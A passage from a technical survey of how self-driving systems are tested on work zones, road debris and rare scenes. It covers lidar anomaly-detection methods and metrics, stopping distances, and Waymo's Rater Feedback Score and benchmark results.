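Cones are a problem for these models too. The models learn to draw lane dividers, crossings and road edges, so even a perfect one will draw the closed lane behind the cones. To be useful at a closure, it would have to learn the temporary edge as a separate type of line. That needs labelled examples, which are hard to obtain. *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested map building on a university campus but could not score the model in an area under construction, because it had no correct map of that area.

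### Missed changes and false alarms

Lowering a detector's threshold lets it find more changes but also produces more false positives. With almost no threshold, the Berlin system found about 90 per cent of the objects on average, but false positives reached 6 per cent in some classes. Its developers considered this a problem because a false positive could make a car brake unnecessarily. When they raised the threshold until almost no false positives remained, the share of objects found fell to about 75 per cent for barriers and for one type of panel.

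Most of the objects the system now missed were far away, and the car would detect them as it got closer, so the higher threshold mainly delays detection. There may be enough time for this in town, but the system tracks objects only within 50 metres, which a car at 100 km/h covers in 1.8 seconds. The software therefore requires fewer detections at higher speeds before counting an object as part of a work zone, with five needed at 50 km/h and only two at 100 km/h.

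Better training data can reduce both false positives and missed objects. The developers checked about 100,000 frames in which an early version had reported roadwork objects, picked out more than 3,200 with mistakes and added them to the training data as counterexamples. False positives fell by over 80 per cent and missed objects by a quarter. A robotaxi company can do this on a much larger scale, because its cars record new mistakes every day.

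False alarms are a more serious problem for map-change detection because real changes are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of outdated squares and wrongly flags 1 per cent of correct ones. Waymo's cars drive four million miles a week, crossing about 215 million 30-metre squares. At Argo's rate of change, about 12,000 would be out of date. The detector would catch nearly 11,000 of these and raise more than two million false alarms, so only one alarm in 200 would be real. If the alarms were divided among the 70 or so remote agents on duty, each agent would receive three a minute around the clock.

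A fleet operator can wait until several cars have flagged the same place before changing the map. This works for a repainted crossing but not for a lane that a crew closed an hour ago, because the cars that would confirm the closure have to reach it before the map shows it.

The two errors also have very unequal consequences. A false alarm on a city street causes a detour, a question to an agent or a few seconds' delay, but on a freeway it can make the car brake hard in front of a truck. A missed closure can put a car among road workers. A driving system can therefore use a different threshold for each response. Weak evidence is enough for slowing down, as in Waymo's June remedy, but braking hard or removing a lane from the fleet's map should require strong evidence.

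## Tests of detecting objects absent from the training data

Cones and barrels come in a few standard shapes, so engineers can add them to a detector's list of classes and collect thousands of examples. Because they cannot do this for everything that might fall off a truck, researchers also test whether a model can flag types of object missing from its training data.

Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, cite an estimate that road debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes a year in the United States between 2011 and 2014. That is roughly one crash per 60 million miles of driving.

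### Why a fixed list of classes fails

A detector that draws boxes around objects learns from pictures in which people have boxed the cars, pedestrians and other objects on a list. Everything outside the boxes counts as background, so the detector learns to ignore a mattress that appears in the pictures without a box. If the pictures contain no mattresses, the detector has little reason to draw a box around one later.

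A segmentation model labels every pixel or lidar point, so it can't skip the mattress, but it has to pick a label from the same list. It gives each class *i* a raw score *fᵢ*, or logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

*pᵢ* = exp(*fᵢ*) ÷ Σ exp(*fⱼ*)

If a point on the mattress gets logits of 6 for road, 2 for vehicle and 1 for vegetation, softmax gives road a probability of 97.6 per cent. A point on ordinary tarmac with logits of 10, 6 and 5 gets the same probability, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The probability therefore does not reflect the much weaker evidence for "road" on the mattress.

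*Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows a model labelling an armchair on the road as road surface. Nekrasov and colleagues show a model labelling a chair as "other vehicle" with high certainty. The second mistake is less dangerous because a self-driving car will normally avoid a vehicle, although it may also wrongly predict that the chair will drive away.

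### Scoring how unfamiliar a point looks

The cheapest remedy keeps the trained model and calculates an anomaly score from its outputs. Entropy, −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*, is high when the model is torn between classes. It doesn't help with the mattress, which has the same probabilities as the tarmac and therefore the same entropy. The energy score uses the logits directly:

*E* = −log Σ exp(*fᵢ*)

The score is about −6 for the mattress and −10 for the tarmac, so a threshold of −8 would separate them. Engineers can also train several models, known as a deep ensemble, and flag the points where the models' predictions differ. All these scores fail if the network produces the same strong logits for the strange object as for a familiar one.

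Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto (2026), in *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation*, look one stage earlier, at the features from which the network calculates its logits. Their method, LIDO, works like this:

1. During training, it averages the features of correctly labelled points in each class to get a typical "prototype" for that class.
2. For a new point, it measures how far the features are from the nearest prototype and multiplies this distance by the entropy.
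3. A second branch learns to give familiar points long feature vectors, so a short vector counts as a sign of an anomaly.
4. The final score is the average of the two branches' scores.

Li and colleagues train their method, NDP, on artificial anomalies. They take a patch of road from a lidar scan, raise part of it with smooth random noise and label the resulting lump as an anomaly. This training includes no real ladders or mattresses, only many odd shapes rising from the road. The approach suits fallen cargo but seems less suited to a trench or a chain hanging across a driveway.

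*Reconstruction-Guided Dual-Branch Learning for LiDAR Anomalous Object Detection* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes RGDB, a system with two branches. One branch learns to reconstruct the features of normal scenes, so a large or oddly patterned reconstruction error suggests an anomaly. The other learns from class labels and artificial objects. When the researchers trained the branches separately, each found objects that the other missed completely.

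### Obstacles without names, and names from text

A car doesn't need to identify a mattress to avoid it. Occupancy methods divide the space around the car into small cubes and estimate which ones contain something. *Occ3D* (2023) explains how to make the training labels from lidar. A cube is labeled occupied if it contains laser points, free if a beam passes through it, and unobserved if no beam reaches it. Treating unobserved cubes as free would label some real obstacles as empty space, because lidar points are sparse and some occupied cubes contain none.

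The road also occupies space, so the software still has to tell a low object from the surface under it. With cubes 20 centimetres high, a thin plank may look like part of the road. Nekrasov and colleagues tried a tool that removes the ground from a lidar scan and leaves the possible obstacles. It worked at short range, but farther away and on uneven roads it often left pieces of ground in the scan or removed real objects.

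Open-vocabulary detectors look for objects by name but aren't limited to a fixed list of classes. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses one such detector, OWL-ViT, to describe unusual scenes. In OWL-ViT, a text model turns each class name into a vector, and the detector compares these vectors with parts of the image. An engineer can add "ladder" by typing the word, but someone has to think of it first, and the image model must have learned what a ladder looks like from pictures on the web.

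*Vision and Language* (2026) describes a system that doesn't need a list of objects. It compares each camera frame with broad phrases such as "hazard on the road" and produces a single number. The number can serve as a warning, but it doesn't locate the hazard, so the planner can't use it to steer round the hazard.

Larger vision-language models can describe a scene in detail. *From Cloud to Edge* (2026) cites a test in which they coped with unfamiliar object classes but were weak at spatial reasoning. The paper adds that nearly all strong results come from very large or cloud-hosted models, while a vehicle needs predictable response times. Waymo describes both weaknesses in its own use of these models.

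### How the tests keep score

Most methods give every point an anomaly score, and a threshold decides which points to flag. Let TP be the anomalous points that the method flags, FN those it misses, FP the normal points it flags and TN those it leaves alone. Then

detection rate = TP ÷ (TP + FN)

false-positive rate = FP ÷ (FP + TN)

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the area under a plot of the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. It equals the chance that a random anomalous point scores higher than a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. Average precision (AP), here applied to points instead of boxes, adds up precision (the share of flagged points that are real) over every step *k* in the detection rate *R*:

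AP = Σ (*R*ₖ − *R*ₖ₋₁) × precisionₖ

FPR95 is the false-positive rate at the threshold where the detection rate reaches 95 per cent. AUROC tends to overstate a method's performance when anomalies are rare. On STU's validation recordings, LIDO has an AUROC of 95 per cent but an AP of only 27.5 per cent, and it wrongly flags more than a third of normal points when detecting 95 per cent of anomalous ones.

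*Perspective Aware Road Obstacle Detection* (2022) points out that scores per point also favour large, close objects. If a nearby mattress returns 390 lidar points and a distant ladder returns 10, a model that finds only the mattress has detected 97.5 per cent of the points but half the objects.

Object scores correct for this. In STU, a predicted object counts as correct if its IoU with the real one is above 0.5. Object recall is the share of real objects that the model finds in this way, and panoptic quality (PQ) also takes account of false objects and loose outlines:

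PQ = average IoU of the matches × TP ÷ (TP + ½FP + ½FN)

RGDB found 1,531 objects and reported 331 false ones. Its recall was 65.7 per cent, so it missed about 799, counting an object again in each scan where it appears. The second factor is therefore 1,531 ÷ 2,096, or 0.73. The average IoU was 0.83, so the PQ was about 0.605.

An IoU rule can be too strict when one prediction covers two neighbouring obstacles, even though the car would avoid both. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) adjusts the measure for such cases, and in one of its examples an obstacle's score rises from 22 to 68 per cent.

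### Why a low false-positive rate isn't enough

*ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) gives the counts needed to convert these rates into numbers of false alarms. STU's validation set has 1,960 scans with 193,879,969 lidar points, of which 87,499 belong to anomalies. Detecting 95 per cent of the anomalous points means correctly flagging about 83,100. The table shows how many normal points are wrongly flagged as well.

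| Method | FPR95 | Normal points flagged | Share of flagged points that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIDO | 34.85% | 67.5 million | 1 in 800 |
| ReinSeg | 10.61% | 20.6 million | 1 in 250 |
| RGDB | 0.08% | 155,000 | 1 in 3 |

As with map changes, false alarms outnumber correct detections because anomalies are rare. Even RGDB's rate looks good partly because STU includes objects placed on the road deliberately. If anomalous points were 1,000 times rarer and both error rates stayed the same, only about one in 1,900 flagged points would be real.

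A car would not brake for every flagged point. False points often lie together or vanish in the next scan, so there are far fewer false obstacles than false points. In 287 scans without any unusual object, RGDB's reconstruction branch still flagged 22,049 points, or 77 per scan, when tested on its own with a threshold set for a 0.1 per cent false-positive rate.

### From camera images to lidar scans

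*Lost and Found* (2016) introduced the first dataset for detecting small lost cargo. The researchers placed objects on roads and filmed them with a stereo camera. Fishyscapes reused some of these pictures and added others with objects pasted in. SegmentMeIfYouCan collected unusual pictures from the web and staged further obstacles.

Scores on Lost and Found, the oldest of these tests, are now high. PixOOD, which ranked first on it in mid-2026, compares each patch of an image with 1,000 prototypes per class. A smaller version scored an average precision (AP) of 87.5 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1.8 per cent at 95 per cent recall (FPR95) in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, 2026).

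That result counts only pixels on the road and pavement. Over the whole picture, AP fell to 0.2 per cent because the model flagged large areas of buildings, plants and sky. A car with an HD map could limit its search to the mapped road, so the higher score is more relevant to Waymo than to a car without a map. The map helps less in a work zone where the temporary route leaves the mapped road.

de Martino and colleagues also made PixOOD about 18 times faster on a small onboard computer, reaching 75 images a second. They measured this speed on images 640 pixels wide, but the 87.5 per cent AP on images 2,048 pixels wide. A small obstacle covers only about a tenth as many pixels in the smaller image.

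CODA collects scenes with unusual objects from the validation data of existing driving datasets. Its three original parts contain 1,500 scenes with both camera and lidar data. Nekrasov and colleagues object that some of its "anomalies", including cones and barriers, may also appear in the training data. CODA is therefore a better test of detecting rare objects than of detecting objects absent from the training data.

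Their own dataset, STU, avoids this overlap by using objects that the team checked were not in the training data, including ladders, car seats, buckets and a surfboard. A vehicle with eight cameras and a 128-beam lidar recorded 70 sequences with anomalies. The team staged 68 of these on quiet roads, driving at up to 50 km/h, and came across the objects in the other two in traffic. The public can use 19 sequences for validation, while the team withholds the labels of the other 51 for testing.

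A typical scan has about 100,000 points, of which a few dozen belong to an anomaly. In initial tests, methods adapted from camera images failed almost completely. Later methods did far better, including COVAL, which trains on scans with some regions artificially hidden from the sensor.

| Method | Recordings | AP | FPR95 | Object recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Validation | 6.9% | 37.3% | 17.7% |
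| LIDO | Validation | 27.5% | 34.9% | 31.9% |
| NDP | Validation | 74.2% | 1.4% | 50.5% |
| COVAL | Validation | 89.0% | 0.13% | 67.9% |
| RGDB | Validation | 90.0% | 0.08% | 65.7% |
| Deep ensemble | Hidden test | 5.2% | 58.1% | 16.8% |
| NDP | Hidden test | 61.3% | 3.3% | 25.6% |

Much of this progress came from better artificial anomalies. Li and colleagues' model had an average precision of 2.1 per cent when they trained it only on leftover objects from the original data, such as bins and parking meters, and 67.1 per cent when they trained it only on the artificial lumps.

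The scores for COVAL and RGDB, the newest methods, come from the validation recordings and probably overstate how well they would do elsewhere. NDP's object recall fell from 50.5 per cent on validation to 25.6 per cent on the hidden test. RGDB leads COVAL by one point in AP, though COVAL finds slightly more objects. That lead may be due to RGDB using up to four earlier scans while the others use one.

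Point scores also improved faster than object scores. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, neither of the two separately trained branches of Jiang and colleagues' system flagged any point on 429 appearances of an object. A car needs only a few points to start slowing down, so complete misses matter more than inaccurate outlines.

STU's recordings come from clear days. *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) presents 12,661 scans that also cover night, rain and snow, with objects such as ladders, shopping carts and fallen signs. LIDO had the lowest FPR95, wrongly flagging 32.7 per cent of normal points when set to find 95 per cent of the anomalous ones, but its average precision (AP) was only 4.4 per cent. The method with the highest AP, 12.6 per cent, had to flag every normal point to find the same share of anomalous ones.

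DriveOSS's test scans each contain about seven times as many anomalous points as STU's validation scans, which should normally make a high AP easier to reach. LIDO's fall from 27.5 to 4.4 per cent therefore suggests that the DriveOSS scenes are harder. Yan and colleagues did not test NDP, COVAL or RGDB, so the best methods may do much better on DriveOSS than these results suggest.

### Detection range and stopping distance

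A detection is useful only if it leaves the car enough road. With speed *v*, reaction time *t* and deceleration *a*, the stopping distance is

*d* = *v* × *t* + *v*² ÷ (2*a*)

A car at 65 miles an hour (29 m/s) travels 29 metres during one second of reaction and another 70 while braking at 6 m/s², so it needs about 100 metres to stop. *R4D* (2022) gives 145 metres as a normal freeway stopping distance, 183 for a truck and 278 on a wet road.

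At 100 metres, an object 15 centimetres high spans 0.086 degrees. The beams of STU's lidar are about 0.35 degrees apart, which leaves gaps of 62 centimetres at that distance, so the object may well fall between two beams. The gaps narrow to 15 centimetres, the object's height, at about 24 metres. In the narrower of STU's cameras, the object would be less than three pixels high at 100 metres. Waymo's sensors may resolve it better, but their advertised range of up to 500 metres does not indicate how small an object they can detect that far away.

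STU scores only objects within 50 metres that return at least five lidar points, which excludes many of the hardest cases. A car travelling at about 43 miles an hour can stop within 50 metres, so the test suits city streets but not freeways. At 65 miles an hour, a car that detected a concrete block at 50 metres would still hit it at about 54 miles an hour.

Even within this range, performance falls steeply with distance. The deep ensemble's AP was 8.5 per cent for points 10 to 20 metres away, 3.4 per cent at 20 to 30 metres and 0.03 per cent at 40 to 50 metres. The best models now perform far better. ReinSeg improved on its own lidar-only version at every distance it tested, by about six points within 20 metres, although no method can recover an object's shape from laser beams that miss it.

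Familiar objects are also hard to detect at long range. According to *A2RL Vmax* (2026), most leading 3D detectors target ranges of up to 50 to 80 metres. *Telescope* (Ewen, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) raised mean average precision beyond 250 metres from 0.185 to 0.326 by enlarging the distant parts of camera images. However, its system is designed to detect objects it was trained on, most of which are far larger than a 15-centimetre block.

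### The cost of braking for a plastic bag

A low threshold gives earlier warnings but makes "phantom braking", or braking hard for something harmless or nonexistent, more likely. Suppose a car at 65 miles an hour brakes at 6 m/s² for a plastic bag, and the driver one second behind takes 1.5 seconds to brake equally hard. By then the first car is travelling 9 m/s (20 miles an hour) slower than the second. The second car closes the 29-metre gap and hits the first at that speed difference about four seconds after the first began to brake.

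Anomaly scores measure how unfamiliar something looks, so they do not distinguish well between harmless and dangerous objects. STU's staged objects include balloons and pillows as well as ladders, and a method gets the same credit for finding any of them. *Don't Fool Me Twice* (2026) describes a similar weakness in robots that use vision-language models to look for hazards. These robots often detour around objects that look dangerous but pose no threat to them.

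The threshold also affects how well a system labels familiar objects. When Yan and colleagues set LIDO's threshold to catch 95 per cent of anomalous points in their validation data, its average IoU for known classes in the test data fell from 41 to 23 per cent, largely because the system relabelled normal points as unknown.

Waymo's June remedy slows the car when it suspects a work zone, and the same response would suit possible debris. If the car slows at 2 m/s² during the one-second reaction time while it gathers more data, it can stop in about 89 metres instead of 100. If the object turns out to be a bag, the car has slowed by less than five miles an hour and the driver behind has hardly had to react.

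### What single-scan tests leave out

Waymo's lidar and cameras record a scene many times a second, so a later scan may detect an object that an earlier one missed. However, errors in successive scans are not independent. A chair that looks like a vehicle in one scan will probably look like one in the next, and a harmless shadow can produce the same false alarm ten times. If the errors were independent, a model with a 50 per cent chance of detecting an object in each scan would miss it ten times in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts.

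Jiang and colleagues found that adding earlier scans to the reconstruction branch raised its AP from 76.1 to 83.6 per cent and cut its FPR95 from 1.9 to 0.85 per cent. Single-scan scores therefore understate how well a moving car can detect unfamiliar objects, though by much less than the coin-toss calculation implies.

The evidence on combining sensors is mixed. Adding eight cameras to the lidar raised ReinSeg's AP from 30.0 to 35.7 per cent. In DriveOSS, adding cameras to one model lowered its AUROC and AP under all five anomaly scores. How the sensors are combined seems to matter a lot. ReinSeg lets the images change each lidar feature by at most 10 per cent, and its AP fell to 18.4 per cent without this limit. Neither dataset includes radar, which Waymo's cars also carry.

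These tests also don't cover what the car does after detecting an object. The best response may be to brake, swerve or drive over it. Swerving can take less distance than braking, but the neighbouring lane must be free. Moving two metres sideways with a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s² takes about 1.6 seconds, so at 65 miles an hour the car needs 76 metres to swerve, including the reaction time, compared with 100 metres to stop. Driving over the object is sensible if it is flat cardboard but dangerous if it is a steel bracket of the same size.

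To decide whether to brake, swerve or drive over an object, a car must estimate the object's height and hardness, and the traffic alongside and behind the car. An error in those estimates can cause a crash even when the car detects the object, as happened when a Waymo car gave a utility pole a low damage score. STU and DriveOSS label where unusual objects are, but not how hard they are or how a car should respond to them.

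## Scoring planned paths on recorded rare scenes

Open-loop tests go beyond perception tests by scoring the path a model proposes for the next few seconds of a recorded scene. The best-known set of rare scenes for these tests comes from Waymo.

### Waymo's collection of rare scenes

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Waymo Open Dataset for End-to-End Driving, a collection of 4,021 recordings from Waymo's cars, each 20 seconds long. A model receives images from eight cameras that together cover every direction, the car's path, speed and acceleration over the past four seconds, and a command to go straight, left or right. It must then output the car's position at 20 moments over the next five seconds.

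The models receive no HD map or lidar data, so every hazard in the dataset is unmapped for them. The command gives little help with hazards because it covers turns and exits but not lane changes, swerves or speed.

Developers train models on 2,037 of the recordings and check progress on another 479. The remaining 1,505 are for the official test, and Waymo withholds the last eight seconds of each.

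Waymo sorts the scenes into 11 types: construction, intersections, pedestrians, cyclists, multi-lane manoeuvres, single-lane manoeuvres, cut-ins, foreign object debris, special vehicles, hand-picked "spotlight" scenes and others. Construction covers detours around closed roads, people directing traffic and road surfaces damaged by the work. Foreign object debris includes animals and flooded roads as well as boxes, glass and metal, so a model's debris score mixes objects on the road with changes to the road surface.

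### The 0.03 per cent estimate

Xu and colleagues estimate that scenes like these make up about 0.03 per cent of driving. They applied automated search rules to 6,391,012 miles of recent recordings, and the rules kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1 per cent. Human reviewers keep about 30 per cent of what the rules select:

6,888 × 0.30 ÷ 6,391,012 ≈ 0.0003

That is about one mile in 3,100, which is rare for a single driver. But at four million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would drive about 1,300 such miles every week.

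The estimate depends heavily on the search rules. An ordinary coned-off lane that causes no difficulty doesn't qualify, so the estimate is not the share of driving that passes road works. The reviewers could remove wrongly selected scenes but could not add scenes that the rules had missed. The rules also rely on labels from Waymo's own software, such as detected objects and predicted movements. The search was therefore probably less likely to find closures where the software detected nothing unusual, which are the closures most relevant to the freeway incidents.

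### Why distance to the recorded path is a poor score

The usual open-loop score is the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between the proposed path and the recorded one. It works well when there is only one reasonable path.

Suppose a sofa is lying in the lane and the recorded car passed two metres to the left of its centre. A planner that passes two metres to the right is just as safe, but it is four metres from the recorded path at that point. A planner that drives straight into the sofa is only two metres away, so it gets a better score for distance. Training a planner to minimise this distance has the same problem. If half the recorded drivers went left and half went right, the path with the smallest average squared error runs through the middle of the sofa.

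Other tests check the proposed path for collisions, which requires knowing the position and future movement of everything nearby. Xu and colleagues consider this impractical for hazards such as a flock of birds.

### The Rater Feedback Score

Waymo's alternative, the Rater Feedback Score (RFS), compares the proposed path with three paths that people have rated. Waymo produces the ratings like this:

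1. Reviewers watch the recording and pick the moment when the hazard is visible and the car has just begun to respond, for example by braking.
2. A prediction model generates up to 64 possible paths from that moment. Software narrows them down, usually to fewer than 12, and the reviewers choose three, including at least one good one.
3. The reviewers rate each path from 0 to 10. A path starts with 10 points and loses two for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Reviewers may deduct more when a path has several faults.

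Under these rules, a path with one safety fault and no other faults can still get 8.

The RFS looks at the proposed path at two moments, three and five seconds ahead. Let *s* be the rating of one of the three paths, *a* the distance by which the proposed path is ahead of or behind it, and *b* the sideways distance. *A* and *B* are the tolerances for these distances. The proposed path then scores

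*s* × 0.1^*m*, where *m* = max(*a* ÷ *A*, *b* ÷ *B*) − 1, or 0 if that is negative

Within the tolerances, the proposed path gets the full rating. Outside them, the score falls by a factor of ten for each further multiple of the tolerance. These are the full tolerances:

| | At 3 seconds | At 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways (*B*) | 1.0 m | 1.8 m |
| Ahead or behind (*A*) | 4.0 m | 7.2 m |

These limits apply in full when the rated path starts at 11 m/s (25 mph) or more. Below 1.4 m/s they are half as large, and in between they increase linearly with speed. At each of the two moments, only the highest of the three scores counts. The RFS is the average of the two results, with a minimum of 4.

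Say that a crew has coned off the car's lane and the car approaches at 6.2 m/s (14 mph). The tolerances are then three quarters of those in the table. The reviewers gave 10 to a path that moves left into the open lane, 8 to one that stops before the cones and 4 to one that drives through them. The planner proposes moving left, but a little late. At three seconds its path is 0.9 metres to the right of the best one and one metre behind it. The sideways tolerance is 0.75 metres, so the ratio is 1.2 and *m* is 0.2:

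10 × 0.1^0.2 ≈ 6.3

At five seconds the path is one metre too far to the right, within the tolerance of 1.35 metres, so it gets 10. The other two rated paths are too far away to affect the score. The RFS is the average of 6.3 and 10, or about 8.2.

*NTR* (2026) and *Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) describe the rule slightly differently from Waymo's published formula. In their description, the score comes from the nearest rated path, not the one that gives the highest score. If a proposed path is within tolerance of two paths rated 10 and 5, but closer to the one rated 5, it gets 10 under Waymo's formula and 5 under their description.

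The tolerances suit an open road better than a work zone. A car two metres wide, centred in a temporary channel 3.4 metres wide, has 70 centimetres to spare on each side. At 25 mph or more, a path 90 centimetres to the right of the ideal one gets full marks even though the car would hit the cones.

A collision can also fall between the two scored moments, at three and five seconds. At 25 mph, a box 44 metres ahead is four seconds away. A good path starts to swerve just before three seconds and is on its way back at five. A path straight through the box can be within tolerance at both moments and get the same score.

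The lower limit of 4 also makes some bad paths hard to distinguish from good ones. A path that runs into a group of workers gets at least 4, as does a good path that none of the reviewers rated.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

For its 2025 challenge, Waymo built a deliberately simple baseline by fine-tuning Google's Gemini on only the training recordings. It scored slightly below Swin-Trajectory, a lightweight entry that scored 7.54. The winner was Poutine, a vision-language model that scored 7.99. Rowe and colleagues trained it on 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan and 11 hours of Waymo's rare scenes, then used reinforcement learning with the RFS as the reward. Before the reinforcement learning, its test score was 7.91.

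*How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) reports the best published score as of October 2026, 8.135. It adds a controller to Alpamayo 1.5, an Nvidia driving model that writes out its reasoning before it produces a path. The controller adjusts how strongly the reasoning affects the path. The best earlier method in the paper's comparison scored 8.079. The top published score has risen by only 0.15 in the 16 months since the challenge.

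Few models score near 4. In tests by Rowe and colleagues on the validation scenes, even two general vision-language models with no driving training scored 5.4 and 5.6. The path the recorded car actually drove scored 8.13, and an early version of Poutine scored 8.12.

Waymo's recordings include both manual and autonomous driving, so the recorded path is not a purely human benchmark. Other paths can also score higher than it does. The best-rated path in each scene scores at least its own rating, which is never below 6 and usually near the top of the scale. The recorded path may score lower because the car drove in a way that reviewers would mark down, or because its path was too far from the three they rated.

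These scores don't show that the best models now drive as well as the recorded cars, mainly because the recorded car drove through the whole scene, while the model only proposed a path for five seconds of it. Scores on the test and validation scenes also aren't directly comparable, since the early version of Poutine scored 0.21 lower on the test scenes. Outsiders can't score the recorded paths in the test set because Waymo withholds them.

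A model could also average about 8.1 while making many serious errors. Scoring 9 in 82 per cent of scenes and 4 in the rest gives the same average as scoring 8.1 in every scene.

### Construction and debris scenes

*HERMES* (Tang, You and colleagues, 2026) gives official test scores by scene type for its own model and four others. All five are well behind the leaders.

| Model | All types | Construction | Debris | Spotlight |
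|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEMMA | 6.32 | 6.33 | 6.08 | 5.51 |
| LightEMMA | 6.52 | 7.18 | 7.06 | 5.71 |
| AutoVLA | 6.94 | 7.46 | 7.07 | 5.62 |
| Dream-VLA | 7.17 | 7.29 | 7.01 | 5.76 |
| HERMES | 7.39 | 7.66 | 7.40 | 6.44 |

Xu and colleagues report 7.56 for AutoVLA, so the table probably refers to a different version of it.

All five models did better on construction scenes than on average, though the difference for OpenEMMA was negligible. Most performed close to their average on debris. Every model did worst on the hand-picked spotlight scenes.

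This seems at odds with Waymo's trouble at freeway closures, probably because the scenes are different. The dataset's freeway scenes mostly involve other vehicles cutting in. On a city street with road works, the right response is often to slow down and follow the car in front, which a model can do without interpreting the cones. The wide tolerances also make a narrow temporary channel look easier than it is.

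The test is also easier because, at the scored moment, the recorded car has already begun to respond and the model receives its past motion. If the car has just started braking, a model can do fairly well by continuing to brake. In validation tests by Tang and colleagues, removing the past motion cut HERMES's score from 6.81 to 5.51, while removing the written descriptions of hazards cut it only to 6.21. Some of the larger drop is natural, since a still image doesn't show the car's speed. But the scenes don't test whether a model would have begun to respond to the closure, which is the step Waymo's cars got wrong in Phoenix.

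### Teaching a model to reason about cones

WorkDrive, which Jiang and colleagues published in July 2026, is an attempt to teach a vision-language model the link between cones and the right path. It uses recordings from ROADWork, the work-zone dataset, and has three stages:

1. Vision software lists the objects in each image, with their rough distance and whether they are in the car's way.
2. A large language model uses the list to write a short explanation of what the driver did, in the form of a decision and its causes. It has to identify the causes without seeing later images, so that it can't work backwards from the outcome.
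3. A smaller model, with eight billion parameters, learns to produce an explanation, a steering decision and a path. Reinforcement learning then rewards it when the path matches the steering decision.

The researchers trained it on 801 clips and tested it on 110 others. The table shows the ADE in pixels and the share of paths that ran into an obstacle.

| Model | ADE (pixels) | Paths hitting an obstacle |
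|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, without training on the task | 16.1 | 17.4% |
| Small model trained on paths only | 12.1 | 14.7% |
| With explanations | 11.9 | 12.3% |
| With explanations and steering decisions | 11.0 | 11.5% |
| With reinforcement learning as well | 10.7 | 7.0% |

The explanations alone made little difference to the ADE. Most of the improvement came from making the model state a steering decision and then follow it. The consistency reward could have encouraged a useless strategy, since a model that always outputs "go straight" and then drives straight is perfectly consistent. Errors and collisions fell, which suggests that the model didn't learn this strategy.

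The final model's planned path hit something in one test case in 14. The main results don't include a collision rate for the recorded drivers' paths, so some of these collisions may be false alarms caused by how the test defines a collision.

Pixels are also a poor unit for planning. With a camera 1.5 metres above the road and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a vertical error of ten pixels equals about 70 centimetres at ten metres, but about six metres at 30 metres. Nearly all of WorkDrive's gain was in the later part of the path. Over the first five points, the ADE was 0.74 pixels both before and after the extra training.

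### Models that don't follow their own reasoning

*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models act on the reasoning they write. Its dataset, KITScenes LongTail, has 1,000 nine-second scenes from south-west Germany, including construction zones, road closures, accidents, snow and overtaking at over 100 km/h. Each scene comes with an instruction, such as to overtake a truck on the right.

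Their multi-maneuver score also compares a proposed path with several reference paths, but it penalizes crashes more strictly than the RFS does. A path close to the expert's scores up to 10, one with the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed up to 7, and a safe one that ignores the instruction up to 4. A path that leaves the road scores 1, and one that crashes scores 0. A path that resembles none of the references scores at most 3.5.

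Nvidia's Alpamayo 2 scored highest of the models tested, with an average of 5.06 and a median of 3.5. GPT-5.6 Luna, a general-purpose model, averaged 4.05. UniAD, an older end-to-end model that doesn't produce written reasoning, averaged 3.29. None of these models was trained on the dataset, and a score of 10 may not be realistic for them. When the researchers reduced the expert's driving to simple commands such as "steer slightly to the left" and converted these back into paths, the paths averaged only 5.93.

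The models' written reasoning often did not match their planned paths. In one example, a model wrote that the right side of its lane was closed ahead and that it would slow down and steer slightly left, but its path went straight on at the same speed. Depending on the model, the path matched all the stated actions in 3 to 50 per cent of scenes. For eight of the ten models, a path converted directly from the stated actions scored better than the path the model had produced.

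The two exceptions were the Alpamayo models, which were also the best planners. Alpamayo 2's path fully matched its reasoning in 14 per cent of scenes, and its score rose very slightly when the researchers hid the reasoning from the part that produces the path. In WorkDrive, training a small model to keep its path consistent with its reasoning helped it at road works, but a planner can evidently do well without that consistency.

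A model's correct explanation of a lane closure is therefore weak evidence that it would drive through it correctly. The same applies to any video where a driving system appears to narrate its decisions.

### How people drive through road works

Each recorded path shows what one driver did at one closure. Zhang, Ergan and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving in Road Construction Zones*, instead had 33 people use a steering wheel and pedals to drive past the same simulated urban work zones. The study used three work-zone designs under six conditions: a standard closure, a missing warning sign, rain, a curve, darkness and surrounding trucks. In one design, a person in virtual reality played a road worker and placed the cones as the driver approached.

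This produced 1,183 recorded encounters. The researchers trained models to predict a driver's path over the next five seconds from the previous two. Assuming that the car would keep its current speed and direction gave an average error of 7.2 metres. Their own model, WZDrive, reduced this to 1.1 metres, but only the best of its six predictions counted each time, and a real car has to choose one path.

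Adding information about the work zone reduced the average error of all six published models in the comparison, by between 1 and 15 per cent. Removing the information about the work zone and its workers from WZDrive raised the average error by 8 per cent and the error at the end of the path by 13 per cent. Removing the driver's recent steering and pedal use raised the average error more, by 17 per cent. As in Waymo's dataset, the manoeuvre a driver has just begun is a strong clue to the path that follows.

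Predicting what a driver will do is a different task from planning a good path. Some of the participants crashed into the work zone or a pole, and one drove onto the kerb. A perfect prediction would include the crashes that a good planner would avoid.

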